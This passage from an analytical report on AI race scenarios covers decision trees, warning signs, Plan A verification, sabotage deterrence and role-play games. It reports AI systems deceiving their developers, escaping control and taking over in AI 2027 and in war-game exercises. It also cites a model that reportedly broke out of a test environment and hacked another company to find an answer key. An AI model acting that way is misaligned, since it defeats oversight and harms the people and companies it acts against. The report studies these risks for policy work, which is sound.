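The largest gap in the roadmap is the rivals' reasoning. C1 deploys early because others are racing, but the roadmap doesn't cover what those others know, how close they are or what they would do if C1 waited. If they would wait too, C1's anxiety is a mistake that better information could correct. Role-play can help fill this gap because somebody has to make each rival's choices, as in the game described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

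GoodAI concluded from the roadmap that collaboration and a safety consortium are among the keys to avoiding disaster. That may be true, but the roadmap is not evidence for it, because its designers chose to draw arrows from the consortium to good outcomes and could as easily have drawn one to the consortium collapsing. GoodAI recognised part of the difficulty when it called finding the right incentives to cooperate one of the biggest challenges.

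### The date, the viewpoint and the variables

A map of race scenarios needs a date so that readers can tell which developments its creators knew about. The facts can change while people are still drawing the map. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, worked on a set of AI scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. During that time, Donald Trump won the US presidential election and Chinese developers released competitive open-weight models, and the centre gave one scenario a new ending in response.

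The viewpoint determines whose decisions the map shows in detail. The map should also record when each actor expects AGI, because a government that expects it in 2045 will behave differently from one that expects it in 2028. Afanasjeva and colleagues warned that a government that thinks AGI is far off may misjudge the risk of a rogue actor deploying it unsafely.

A state of the world is a combination of settings for a few variables. For a race, the list should include at least these seven:

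| Variable | Settings to compare | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the prize | Winner takes all, a lasting advantage, many small gains | Sets how much an actor would risk to avoid coming second |
| Number and spacing of leaders | One far ahead, two level, several close together | Sets whether anyone can delay without losing the lead |
| Speed of AI-driven research | Ordinary, several times faster, explosive | Sets how much a month's lead is worth and how long governments have to react |
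| Visibility of progress | Rivals see private models, only public ones, or neither | Sets whether restraint by one side can prompt restraint by the other |
| Cost of safety | Weeks, months or years of delay | Shows, alongside the lead, whether the leader can afford to be careful |
| Degree of state control | Private companies, companies under state direction, a national project | Sets who makes the decisions and which laws or treaties could bind them |
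| Security against theft | Safe from criminals, safe from states, safe from neither | A theft can close a lead overnight or arm a rogue actor |

The loser's share of the prize can affect whether states are able to sustain a mutual pause. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two equal states can sustain one once the cost of catastrophe reaches about 1.6, if the loser gets nothing. With the same technological uncertainty, that threshold falls to about 0.8 if the loser gets 30% of the value of a win.

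The type of technology may affect how the prize is divided. According to Rosa and colleagues, participants in the Tokyo workshop contrasted a single transformative AGI with a "Swiss Army Knife" of many specialised parts. If different actors control different parts, it may be impossible for any one of them to take the whole prize.

Roussel and colleagues use four variables: the gap between the two states, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and technological uncertainty. They call this a minimal set for deciding whether a pause is rational. But their model assumes that each country acts as a single player and knows the size of the gap, and they list both assumptions as ones to relax in later work. A real-world map therefore also needs variables for visibility and state control. The cost of losing control belongs in each actor's row, because actors disagree about it.

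Seven variables produce 128 combinations if each has two settings and 2,187 if each has three. To limit this number, the Centre for Future Generations cut its initial list of 25 variables that could affect important decisions to nine that were as independent of one another as possible. Each could be true or false, which made 512 combinations. The centre discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, starting with pairs and triplets of settings, and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

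Ruling out one pair of settings removes a quarter of the combinations, so each exclusion should be justified. The centre ruled out a US–China arms race in which AI could not yet speed up AI research at least threefold, because it thought governments would not make AI such a high priority before that point. But a race could also begin with a mistaken forecast, and this decision excludes that case.

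Vague settings can also lead researchers to rule out combinations wrongly. The centre's table defines a narrow American lead over China as less than a year, but the centre describes it as *at least* a year when explaining why it is incompatible with a clear front-runner. A front-runner is at least a year ahead of everyone, so the table's definition does rule out an American front-runner, but the other definition easily allows one.

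The centre left security against theft out of its final nine variables because it mostly affects outcomes through other variables, such as how quickly China catches up. That is sensible for keeping a set of scenarios small, but a map meant to show where people can act should include security, because a company can improve its own security more easily than it can slow a rival.

### A worked tree

Suppose C1 leads the race and will soon have a system it could deploy. The figures here are invented. There is a 50% chance that C1 keeps its lead and a 50% chance that a rival catches up. C1 then delays deployment for safety in 60% of cases if it has kept its lead and in 20% if a rival has caught up. A catastrophe follows in 10% of cases with a delay and in 40% without one.

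The outcome needs a definition. Here, a catastrophe means that people permanently lose control of an AI system or that an AI system causes more than a million deaths. A looser definition can group very different harms together. For example, the Centre for Future Generations used a single threshold for large-scale misuse that covered a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or a change of more than 3% in election outcomes.

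To find the chance of each path, multiply the probabilities along it:

| Path | Chance of this path | Chance of catastrophe on it | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead holds, C1 delays | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Lead holds, C1 does not delay | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Lead closes, C1 delays | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Lead closes, C1 does not delay | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **28%** |

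More than half of the danger comes from the last path, in which C1 loses its lead and presses on.

The probabilities after the first branch are conditional, such as the probability that C1 delays if the lead closes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for RAND, recommends asking forecasters conditional questions, because officials can't tell from a bare 20% chance of an event whether anything they do would change it.

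#### Warning signs

A useful warning sign is more common on one branch than on the other, and it appears while there is still time to act. Suppose C1's rival stops publishing its research. If this happens in 80% of cases where the lead is about to close and 30% of cases where it will hold, seeing it raises the chance that the lead will close from 50% to about 73%, and the chance of catastrophe from 28% to about 31%. C1's safety staff can use this information only if they get it before deployment.

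Sarma and colleagues suggest concrete signs for judging the speed of AI-driven research, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume slow progress. But the researchers are wary of trip wires, signs that automatically trigger a set response, because it is hard to know in advance what crossing a threshold will mean. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to stay hard for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

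A reasonable compromise is for each sign to trigger a meeting rather than a policy. If the rival stops publishing, for example, C1's board and its regulator might have to meet within a week to decide whether the odds on the map still make sense.

#### Where to intervene

Analysts can use the tree to compare measures that act at different points in it. One might protect C1's lead, for example by preventing theft. Another might be an agreement that makes C1 more willing to delay after a rival catches up. A third might be a safety method that works without a delay.

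| Change to the tree | Chance that C1 delays | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 28% |
| The lead closes in 20% of cases instead of 50% | 52% | 24.4% |
| A safety method cuts the danger without a delay from 40% to 30% | 40% | 22% |
| An agreement raises delay after the lead closes from 20% to 70% | 65% | 20.5% |

The agreement does best here only on the assumption that it works well. If it raised delay after closure to just 44%, the chance of catastrophe would be 24.4%, the same as from protecting the lead. Below 44%, protecting the lead is better. The parties may also fail to sign the agreement. If the chance that they sign is only 40%, the average chance of catastrophe is 25%, slightly higher than from protecting the lead.

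The tree assumes that a delay by C1 lowers the danger to 10% even after a rival has caught up, which makes sense only if the rival is careful too. If the agreement binds C1 alone, the rival may deploy first. Suppose that the danger when C1 delays and the rival has caught up is therefore 30%. The total danger is then 27.5% with the agreement and 25.2% with protecting the lead. Protecting the lead becomes the better option once the danger after the rival catches up exceeds about 23%. Before choosing the agreement, an analyst should therefore find out whether the rival would sign it and keep to it.

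With the agreement in place, protecting C1's lead as well raises the chance of catastrophe from 20.5% to 21.4%. This happens because the agreement makes C1 delay in 70% of cases when its lead has closed, but C1 still delays in only 60% when its lead has held. A real agreement would probably cover both situations. If C1 delayed in 70% of cases either way, the chance of catastrophe would be 19% with or without protecting the lead. An odd result like this is often a sign that somebody has applied a measure to one branch and forgotten another.

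The calculation also assumes that a secure lead *causes* C1 to delay. Well-run companies may be better at both keeping a lead and taking precautions. Protecting a badly run company's lead would then do less good than calculated.

Finally, in the tree, catastrophe either happens or doesn't. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the same simplification in a model of competing states, where any mixture of bad outcomes can be replaced by a single probability of catastrophe that leads to the same conclusions. For example, a 10% chance of extinction plus a 20% chance of something half as bad counts as a 20% chance of extinction. But two governments may disagree about what is half as bad. The paper notes that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, which can make racing more tempting than a simple model suggests.

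### Common faults

A map drawn from one viewpoint tends to assign fixed odds to rivals' actions. In the worked tree, C1's lead has a 50% chance of closing whatever C1 does. But a rival that hears C1 plans to delay might slow down because it feels less threatened, or speed up because it sees an opening. The remedy is to redraw the map from the rival's side and check that the odds for each company's actions depend on the other's choices.

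Some maps include outcomes without their causes. In GoodAI's roadmap, the appearance of several AGIs may lead to war or to stability, depending on what their creators want. A government that wanted stability would learn little from this about how to achieve it. It would be more useful to know whether the AGIs' owners can detect and survive an attack, and whether they can communicate with each other. If two outcomes follow from the same state, the map should include at least one decision or event that determines which one occurs.

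Overlapping branches count some outcomes twice. For example, "A thief steals C1's model for a rival" is one way that "A rival closes the lead" can happen. If the chance of closure by any route is 50%, including 20 points from theft, drawing the two as separate branches would give a total of 70%. It is better to split closure into theft (20%) and all other routes (30%). GoodAI's three scenarios also overlap. One is about a rushed deployment, another about secrecy and safety work, and the third about gradual progress, and all three could happen in the same world. The overlap is harmless in a set of vivid examples, but it means the scenarios can't be given probabilities that add up to 100%.

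The last common fault is false precision. A result of 20.5% looks like a measurement even when every input is a guess. Suppose the chance that the lead closes is between 30% and 70%, the chance of delay after that is between 10% and 30%, and the danger without a delay is between 20% and 60%. The total chance of catastrophe in the original tree could then range from about 15% to 48%. Yet the agreement as first described does better than protecting the lead at both extremes. Comparisons between policies can be more robust than the totals, so they are usually better to report.

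People disagree about whether to publish probabilities for scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations decided against it because it wanted policymakers to consider each future and the decisions leading to it, not argue about which was most likely. A 2023 project described in *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* combined scenarios with probabilities from professional forecasters. Omitting probabilities avoids false precision, but it doesn't help policymakers choose between two useful measures when they can fund only one.

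There is little evidence on how accurate such numbers are. As Sarma and colleagues point out, nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, and people who forecast next year's test scores well may do badly on vaguer, more distant questions. Wide ranges therefore reflect the uncertainty better than single figures, particularly for dates.

A detailed story can seem more precise than its writers intended. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only about an 11% chance of coming true. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario with two endings, later included a note in which its writers said they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive. The year in the title was the one they had considered most likely.

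## The main race scenarios compared

Four sets of scenarios written since 2025 cover most of the ways an AI race might go. *AI 2027* is a story with two endings. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research in 2027 with a Chinese rival about two months behind, and then finds signs that its best system is deceiving it. In one ending, the company continues and the AI wipes out humanity. In the other, it stops and rebuilds the system so that people can follow its reasoning, and a small committee of people stays in control.

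In 2025 Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that favours halting frontier AI, described four courses governments might take. The same year Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued that states would hold one another back by threatening sabotage. They favoured this strategy and rejected three others.

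The AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, published the newest set of scenarios, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a slowdown agreed between the United States and China, and sketches four alternatives.

| Scenario | *AI 2027* | Barnett and Scher | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race under light regulation | Opening and first ending | Light-Touch | Hands-off (rejected) | Plan D, "do nothing" |
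| Rival national projects | China pools its developers early | US National Project | Monopoly (rejected) | No separate plan |
| Sabotage | American cyberattacks on the Chinese project | Threat of Sabotage | Their main proposal | Plan B |
| A leader spends its lead on safety | Second ending | No separate scenario | No separate strategy | Plan C, "burn the lead" |
| Verified slowdown | None | No separate scenario | Verification, in support of deterrence | Plan A |
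| Indefinite halt | None | Off Switch and Halt | Moratorium (rejected) | Plan S, "shut it all down" |
| Many owners | None | No separate scenario | A danger to prevent | Partly Plan A, which lets others catch up |

One scenario can turn into another. Plans B, C and D can all begin with an attempt to negotiate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that in the group's short stories about these plans, the talks fail because the United States won't let China check American compliance.

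### Companies racing under light regulation

This race starts with several companies no more than a few months apart in AI development, under laws that require them to report on safety but don't limit their speed. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill two members of Congress released in June 2026, is typical in the tools it uses. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* lists transparency rules, third-party audits and $100 million a year for a federal testing centre.

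Each company hands more of its research to AI because it expects its rivals to do the same. Soon the work moves too fast for people to check. Governments, worried about China, then put the same AI systems to work on weapons and robot factories. The most likely bad outcome is that people lose control of these systems.

Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 role-playing exercises, most of which begin a few months before companies automate AI research. To beat one another, players usually let the AIs improve themselves and gave them more and more responsibility. By the end, the AIs could easily take over if the person playing them had decided they were misaligned. In one game, AIs at several companies warned that they might not be able to align the next generation, and the players running the companies told them to go faster. However, the organisers chose the starting point, and some of the games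 were research for *AI 2027*, so the games' resemblance to its plot is only weak evidence for that scenario.

The Hugging Face breach is better evidence because it happened. Kokotajlo says an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of a test environment, then hacked another company to look for the answer key.

The way out of the race is a binding limit that takes effect before AI runs the research. In the exercises, presidents often agreed to shut everything down, but usually after an AI had escaped. Kokotajlo suggests an earlier and milder step, which is to require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training. Research and training now take perhaps half. He guesses that this requirement would slow progress by 25% to 50%.

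The effect might be smaller than that. Reducing research from 50% to 20% of a company's spending cuts its research budget to two fifths of its former size. If total spending grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's has, the research budget would return to its original size in about eight months. The rule would therefore work more like a one-time delay than a lasting slowdown, unless the permitted share kept falling.

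### Rival national projects

A national project becomes likely when a government decides that its AI companies leak too much or hold too much power. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought *AI 2040* was missing a government takeover of this kind. The Defense Production Act lets American presidents direct private industry, and a candidate whose voters dislike AI companies would have a motive to use it if elected.

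In this scenario, a government merges its country's AI developers, pools their chips and classifies their research. A rival government sees this as a bid for dominance and does the same. Each side then has to guess at the other's progress, and the most likely disaster is an attack by the side that believes it is losing.

The secrecy may not work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a project built from today's components could have Chinese back doors in its data centres, and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. A government unwilling to wait that long would have to accept the risk, so it might provoke its rival and still fail to keep its secrets.

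Both governments could admit inspectors, which would turn the race into a verified slowdown. The people running each project also need someone to restrain them. Kokotajlo suggests giving the Supreme Court or a congressional committee oversight of the president's decisions about AI.

### Holding a rival back by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seems about to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals disable the project. They might begin with spying and quiet interference in training, move on to cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. A state that expects this response has little reason to attempt such a project. The main attraction of the arrangement is that it needs no treaty and very little trust.

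The scenario starts with two or more states that are unwilling to come second and can damage one another's data centres. Such damage looks feasible, as TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a warning that relatively cheap attacks could disable today's top AI data centres for months. But the same weaknesses would let an attacker steal the model, and a state that is behind may prefer that to disabling the data centre. In *AI 2027*, China steals OpenBrain's model and the United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because China has already cut its main site off from the internet.

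#### Seeing the threshold in time

Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. Critics of *AI 2040* doubt that anything comparable exists for AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a warning that comes from a panel of experts, who are known for disagreeing and who conclude that someone may have made the AI equivalent of a launch.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that in any month there is a 2% chance that a rival has begun a runaway intelligence explosion. Spies raise the alarm in 90% of the months when one has begun and in 10% of the months when none has. An alarm is then correct only about 16% of the time. In a year with no explosion, there is a 72% chance of at least one false alarm.

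If better monitoring cuts false alarms to 1% of months, an alarm is correct about 65% of the time, and the chance of at least one false alarm during the year falls to 11%. Even a strategy of threats therefore depends on inspection. Hendrycks seems to agree, since he wrote in a comment to the AI Futures Project that a third of the discussion of MAIM concerned verification.

A defender of deterrence could reply that the line doesn't have to be exact, because a cautious government that doesn't know where it is will stop well short. Early sabotage can also be mild, so a mistake need not start a war. But a government that thinks it is nearly finished may gamble on crossing the line before anyone is sure, and an intelligence explosion that takes a month leaves very little time to find out.

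#### Whether threats would escalate

Quiet sabotage leads the victim to hide its work and defend it better, so the next attack has to be stronger. An open attack on a data centre near Washington could start a nuclear war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend keeping data centres away from cities and making the steps of retaliation clear in advance.

Plan A contains a milder version, which the group calls mutually assured compute destruction. It covers only data centres built after the agreement. Either their chips would stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code, or the data centres would be built in third countries, for example America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's new chips without attacking its home territory.

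A country that did this would expect to lose its own new chips in return. Kokotajlo sees this as an advantage, because nobody would press the button over a tariff. That makes sense for an obvious emergency, but cheating could happen in many small steps, none of them serious enough to justify wrecking an economy. Kokotajlo concedes that if a new American president pushed ahead with a fairly convincing safety argument, other countries might be "too chicken" to act. *Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the opposite danger, that a country whose economy relied less on AI might destroy everyone's chips to gain an advantage.

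Sabotage could probably delay a rival by months, but it seems unlikely to keep the peace for a decade, because every successful attack gives the victim a reason to hide its work better. The rivals' shared vulnerability to sabotage would be most useful as an argument for negotiating inspections.

### A leader that spends its lead on safety

In this scenario, one developer or country is comfortably ahead, finds something alarming and slows down to deal with it. Under Plan C, the United States regulates its companies only as far as it can without letting China overtake them, which allows a delay of a few months. Plan B adds sabotage to extend the lead.

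The most likely failure is that the safety work takes longer than the lead lasts, and Kokotajlo thinks the work will probably take more than a year. An AI that knows it is misaligned may hide this, so testing won't reveal every fault. Researchers may have to abandon a design and start again several times, and the safer design may need more computing power.

The second ending of *AI 2027* avoids extinction but leaves a few people with enormous power, because the pause does not change who owns the winning system. The leader's best option is to offer its rival an agreement early in the pause, while it still has a lead to give up in exchange.

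### The case for racing

One argument for racing is that a careful country needs a lead before it can stop. If it slows down before its rival does, it may lose both the time it hoped to use for safety and the strength it needed for bargaining. If the rival is more reckless, the world ends up with a more dangerous AI than if the careful country had hurried.

Superintelligence may also be a long way off. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this the strongest and loudest objection to the plan. If it is right, governments would make large sacrifices to slow development that was already slow, and the controls might remain after the fear that led to them had passed. Séb Krier, a policy researcher, prefers the trial and error that societies have always used, with exceptions for a few dangers such as biological weapons. The group answers his criticism in *Our response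 to Séb Krier on Plan A*.

The best argument for racing, though, is that a failed slowdown could be worse than none. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, compares Plan A to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden buildings. Companies would keep adding computing power during the agreement, and they could use all of it at once if the agreement broke down. By Kokotajlo's own estimate, a project that was a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month away in 2033. Davidson adds that a cheater could use every dangerous method that researchers had published and regulators had banned, and that more companies and countries would be able to cheat.

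Suppose, using invented figures, that racing now carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, a slowdown that holds carries a 10% risk, and a slowdown that breaks down carries a 60% risk. Attempting a slowdown is then worse than racing if the chance of a breakdown is above 40%. A chance that high is plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

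This is why destroying new chips matters so much to Plan A. If the destruction worked perfectly, a breakdown of the agreement would return the world to a 30% risk, so even a fragile agreement would be worth trying. If it worked half the time, racing would be better only if the chance of a breakdown were above 57%.

Kokotajlo also disputes that slowing down would let China win the race. He argues that Chinese developers copy American methods, learn from the outputs of American models and probably benefit from spying, so they would slow down too if American developers did. This is plausible while China is behind, but offers little reassurance once China is able to take the lead.

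Racing makes the most sense to someone who thinks treaties are fragile and AI is fairly easy to control. Kokotajlo thinks losing control is more likely than not under race conditions, in which case the main effect of being ahead is to determine whose AI gets out of control first.

### Plan A and a verified slowdown

In *AI 2040*, companies would build superintelligence in 2030 if governments left them alone. AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 American election, and in 2029 the United States and China make a deal. They stop developing AI for about six months while they install monitoring equipment. Progress then resumes under a ceiling on capabilities, which both governments raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop again when AI matches the best human experts, and they use it to work on alignment. Superintelligence follows in 2040.

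The two governments don't trust each other, so everything depends on knowing where the chips are. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of the writing to Plan A, describes three steps:

1. Put inspectors in the few companies that design and manufacture AI chips, and let them sell only to licensed customers.
2. Find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records help to trace the rest. The group expects to find 98.5% of them.
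3. Move the chips to data centres that the other side can inspect and monitor.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) offers some support from outside the group. It found that, even on pessimistic assumptions, countries could verify rules for AI data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Kokotajlo is more hopeful and estimates that a crash programme would take 6 to 18 months. Until the equipment was ready, inspectors could visit each site to check that the chips were cold, but customers would lose service in the meantime. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that verification would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

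The group also wants what it calls total research transparency. Companies would publish their training methods and a live record of what their research computers were doing, but not their trained models or their customers' conversations. Rival companies and academics could then spot a dangerous experiment at once, whereas a visiting auditor might miss it or arrive a month late. Openness should also reduce the reward for hurrying, as it does in Gan's model, but it can't do this alone. According to a podcast host who commented on the announcement, Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's six authors, accepts that it would be essential for regulators to slow new methods.

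There would be no world regulator. Each country would supervise its own companies, see what the others were doing, and object.

The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even then. Together, these figures imply a 4% to 17% chance that the world takes this route and avoids total catastrophe. About ten of the group's exercises began with an informal deal. These went much better on average, but some still failed. In one, governments restricted computing power without looking at how companies used it, alignment research made little progress, and a new administration lifted the limits.

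#### A method that needs little computing power

Counting chips helps little if someone can build superintelligence with only a few. Several readers raised this with the AI Futures Project, and one wanted to make it a crime to share new methods outside a group of vetted researchers.

The danger grows over time because training gets cheaper. If methods become six times as efficient every year, a training run that costs $140 million today would cost about $18,000 in five years. If they become only twice as efficient every year, it would cost about $4.4 million. Plan A therefore has to slow improvements in methods as well as count chips, but regulators can't inspect an idea the way they can inspect a building. In one commenter's scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague account of a new technique, and an American regulator with 200 staff takes months to notice that it matters. By then, other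 companies have copied it.

Plan A's answer is that regulators would ban the most dangerous research, and that openness makes investing in new methods less profitable. Kokotajlo opposes secrecy because the public needs information to judge safety claims, but he would consider it if governments could limit the harm. He also argues that anyone who thinks a small cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect that, without a deal, the large companies would get there in a few months. His argument is a good reason to prefer Plan A to an unrestricted race, but it doesn't show that Plan A could last until 2040.

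#### Secret sites

In the group's story about cheating, the Chinese Communist Party hides a data centre under a hydroelectric power station. The data centre holds the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip used as a standard unit. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, and half of them do AI research. The declared projects therefore have 200 times as much research computing as the secret one, which doesn't reach superintelligence until about 2044.

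That date depends on how quickly research slows when computing is scarce. As a rough check, suppose that the secret project has one year of normal work left when the pause begins in 2030. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, the project needs about 14 years, which matches the group's date. If speed rises only with the cube root, it needs about six years and finishes well before 2040. The date also depends on the size of the hidden stock. If the project had all of the missing 1.5% of the world's chips, or 3 million, it would need about six years even under the square-root rule.

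The paper gives three replies to the concern about a secret site. The declared projects can speed up to stay ahead, intelligence agencies would probably find such a large site, and by 2040 AI lie detectors might show whether one exists. Speeding up is the strongest reply, but it means that suspicion of a secret site could restart the race.

Smuggling creates another problem, because the Chinese government may not know where all of China's chips are and so couldn't prove its good faith. Kokotajlo therefore wants the US to either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

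#### Political will

China's leaders may see no need for a deal. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and doubts that this would frighten a rising power into one of the most intrusive agreements in history. One reply is that whichever side is falling behind will want an agreement, so the United States will become keener if China catches up. That still leaves a period when both sides think they can win and may not want a deal.

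The plan also gives no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode the presidents "bargain and threaten" each other by telephone until China bans a risky new method. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that a treaty is supposed to replace such contests, and that neither government would expose its economy to destruction without knowing how disputes would end. The plan's authors reply that they would welcome a better procedure and that theirs is still better than no deal. The second point may be true, but it won't help an official who has to recommend signing.

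Timing could be the biggest obstacle. The agreement begins in 2029, a year before the danger peaks in the scenario, yet Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. By that estimate, the agreement has about an even chance of coming too late. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. Kokotajlo cites the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union as evidence that governments can change course quickly, though that alliance formed only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

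#### Power for those who enforce it

The greatest concern in *Avoiding an AI race* is that regulators will approve a dangerous system by mistake, most likely early on, before they have much experience. Its critics worry more about deliberate abuse.

Krier argues that monitoring equipment designed to catch cheating has no safeguard against a government using it for repression. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan would fully guarantee that no one keeps a record of customers' conversations on just 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, about one in a million. Another 100 million would have a partial guarantee, and 100 billion would have none. By then most business and politics would pass through these machines.

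The response to Krier says that the American government can already look inside data centres and commandeer companies, and that openness would let the public see what officials see. Its authors have also said that Plan A would still work with much more private computing and without its ban on new open-weight models. That concession answers a good part of the complaint about surveillance, and they should build it into the plan. The argument about existing powers is weaker, because a power that a president has to invoke in public and defend in court is harder to abuse than a permanent connection to every machine.

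Another commenter raises a deeper objection, that governments strong enough to carry out Plan A could carry out a version without the privacy. Kokotajlo replies that this is also true of the other plans, and that Plan A at least leaves more companies and countries with advanced AI. Kokotajlo thinks only a complete halt might concentrate power less.

### An indefinite halt

Barnett and Scher propose that governments first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, monitoring and technical means to stop dangerous AI development, and then use it. This requires the public and at least two governments to be frightened enough to give up the benefits of that development. The governments then close the largest training projects, keep existing models running if they seem safe, and wait for alignment research to catch up.

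The halt is most likely to fail by ending before anyone has solved the problem. If chip factories have kept improving during the halt, the new race will be faster than the old one. Several commenters on *AI 2040* therefore proposed destroying the factories and the machines that print advanced chips. One estimated that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate again.

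Kokotajlo thinks this might be as good as Plan A or better. The drawback is that a secret project with 100,000 chips, a minor threat in a world full of AI, would be a serious one in a world that has given it up. The commenter replied that few countries would risk starting such a project when others had just blown up their own factories, and that the hidden chips might wear out in about five years. The way to end a halt is to restart slowly under inspection, once researchers can show that a system is safe. A treaty needs to define at the start what counts as proof of safety, or the halt may end whenever one government loses patience.

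### Powerful AI in many hands

Powerful AI could also spread faster than anyone can control it. This starts when methods leak quickly, training gets cheaper and developers behind the leaders publish their models. Companies adopt these free models, the leaders lose income and no single owner is far enough ahead to dominate.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* describes a good and a bad version of this world. In "A bright winter", AI progress stalls and many owners share useful, limited tools. In "Decentralised mayhem", open systems fuel cyberattacks and destroy public trust. The good version assumes that AI agents still struggle with complicated tasks, which looks out of date now that agents do much of the leading companies' research.

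The most likely disaster is an attack by someone who has removed a model's safeguards. Kokotajlo expects well-funded defenders to win most contests against criminals, but makes an exception for biological weapons, where one successful attack may be enough to cause a disaster. Avoiding this means strengthening defences before the next open-weight model appears, for instance with vaccines and better software security, and keeping the most dangerous models unpublished.

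### Which scenarios late 2026 fits

Each scenario has a sign that would show the world had entered it.

| Scenario | Sign | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race under light regulation | New models help to build the next ones, and no law sets a wait | The White House Accord has no speed limit, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is voluntary |
| Rival national projects | A government merges its developers or takes over their chips | No announced case |
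| Sabotage | A government threatens a rival's data centres or blames a rival for damage to its own | No announced case |
| A leader spends its lead | The leader delays a model for safety while rivals catch up | Anthropic has delayed training by at least six weeks, and OpenAI has paused to fix failures |
| Verified slowdown | The United States and China count each other's chips | Talks and a planned incident channel, but no inspections |
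| Indefinite halt | Governments close training projects and chip factories | No such closures, and spending on computing is still growing |
| Many owners | Anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best private one | The best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best public one, and further behind private ones |

The first scenario fits the current situation best because several companies are close together in the race, AI does a growing share of their research, and the rules mostly concern disclosure and audits.

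The evidence partly supports the last scenario. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a US government commission that even major American firms use Chinese open models because the firms can run them on their own servers. But in Raschka's figures, the gap between open and closed models does not narrow steadily.

The signs of a leader using its lead for safety work are weaker. Anthropic's six weeks are far less than the year or more that Kokotajlo thinks alignment needs, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has let a rival pass it for the sake of safety.

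The American chip rule holds China back without sabotage, but Chinese officials may not care much whether they are held back by a rule or by sabotage. Governments have not left the companies entirely alone either. Kokotajlo says the Trump administration used export controls earlier in 2026 to stop the deployment of a Claude model it feared people could misuse. This is far from a national project, but it shows how quickly an administration that had opposed regulation can intervene.

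The US–China dialogue could become the first step towards a verified slowdown. The American think tank IFP recommends using it to prepare verification measures. A joint trial of such measures at one data centre in each country would be much stronger evidence of a slowdown than another promise to talk. It would also test the verification equipment before either government had to rely on it.

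## How to test a scenario map

Most of the events on a scenario map haven't happened yet, so nobody can look up whether the map is right. An analyst can still search for mistakes by having people role-play the actors, writing out a plan one step at a time, and comparing older maps and older races with what happened later.

### Role-play

In 2017, the Tokyo participants wondered whether simulation games could help people understand the race. One of them, Shahar Avin of Cambridge, had tried an unstructured role-playing exercise that July. It grew into Intelligence Rising, the game that *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* is based on.

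A session usually has 8 to 12 players and lasts between four and five hours. Two teams play governments, normally those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years and goes roughly like this:

1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team picks two policy actions, which can be anything its players think of, from offering visas to researchers to bribing a rival's engineers.
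3. Each team divides its research effort among the technologies on a chart. Some make AI more capable and others make it safer.
4. The facilitator works out the results of all the moves at once, using each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power. Teams can keep moves secret.

"Radically transformative AI", which includes AGI, is at the top of the chart. When a team deploys it, a dice roll partly determines whether the system is safe.

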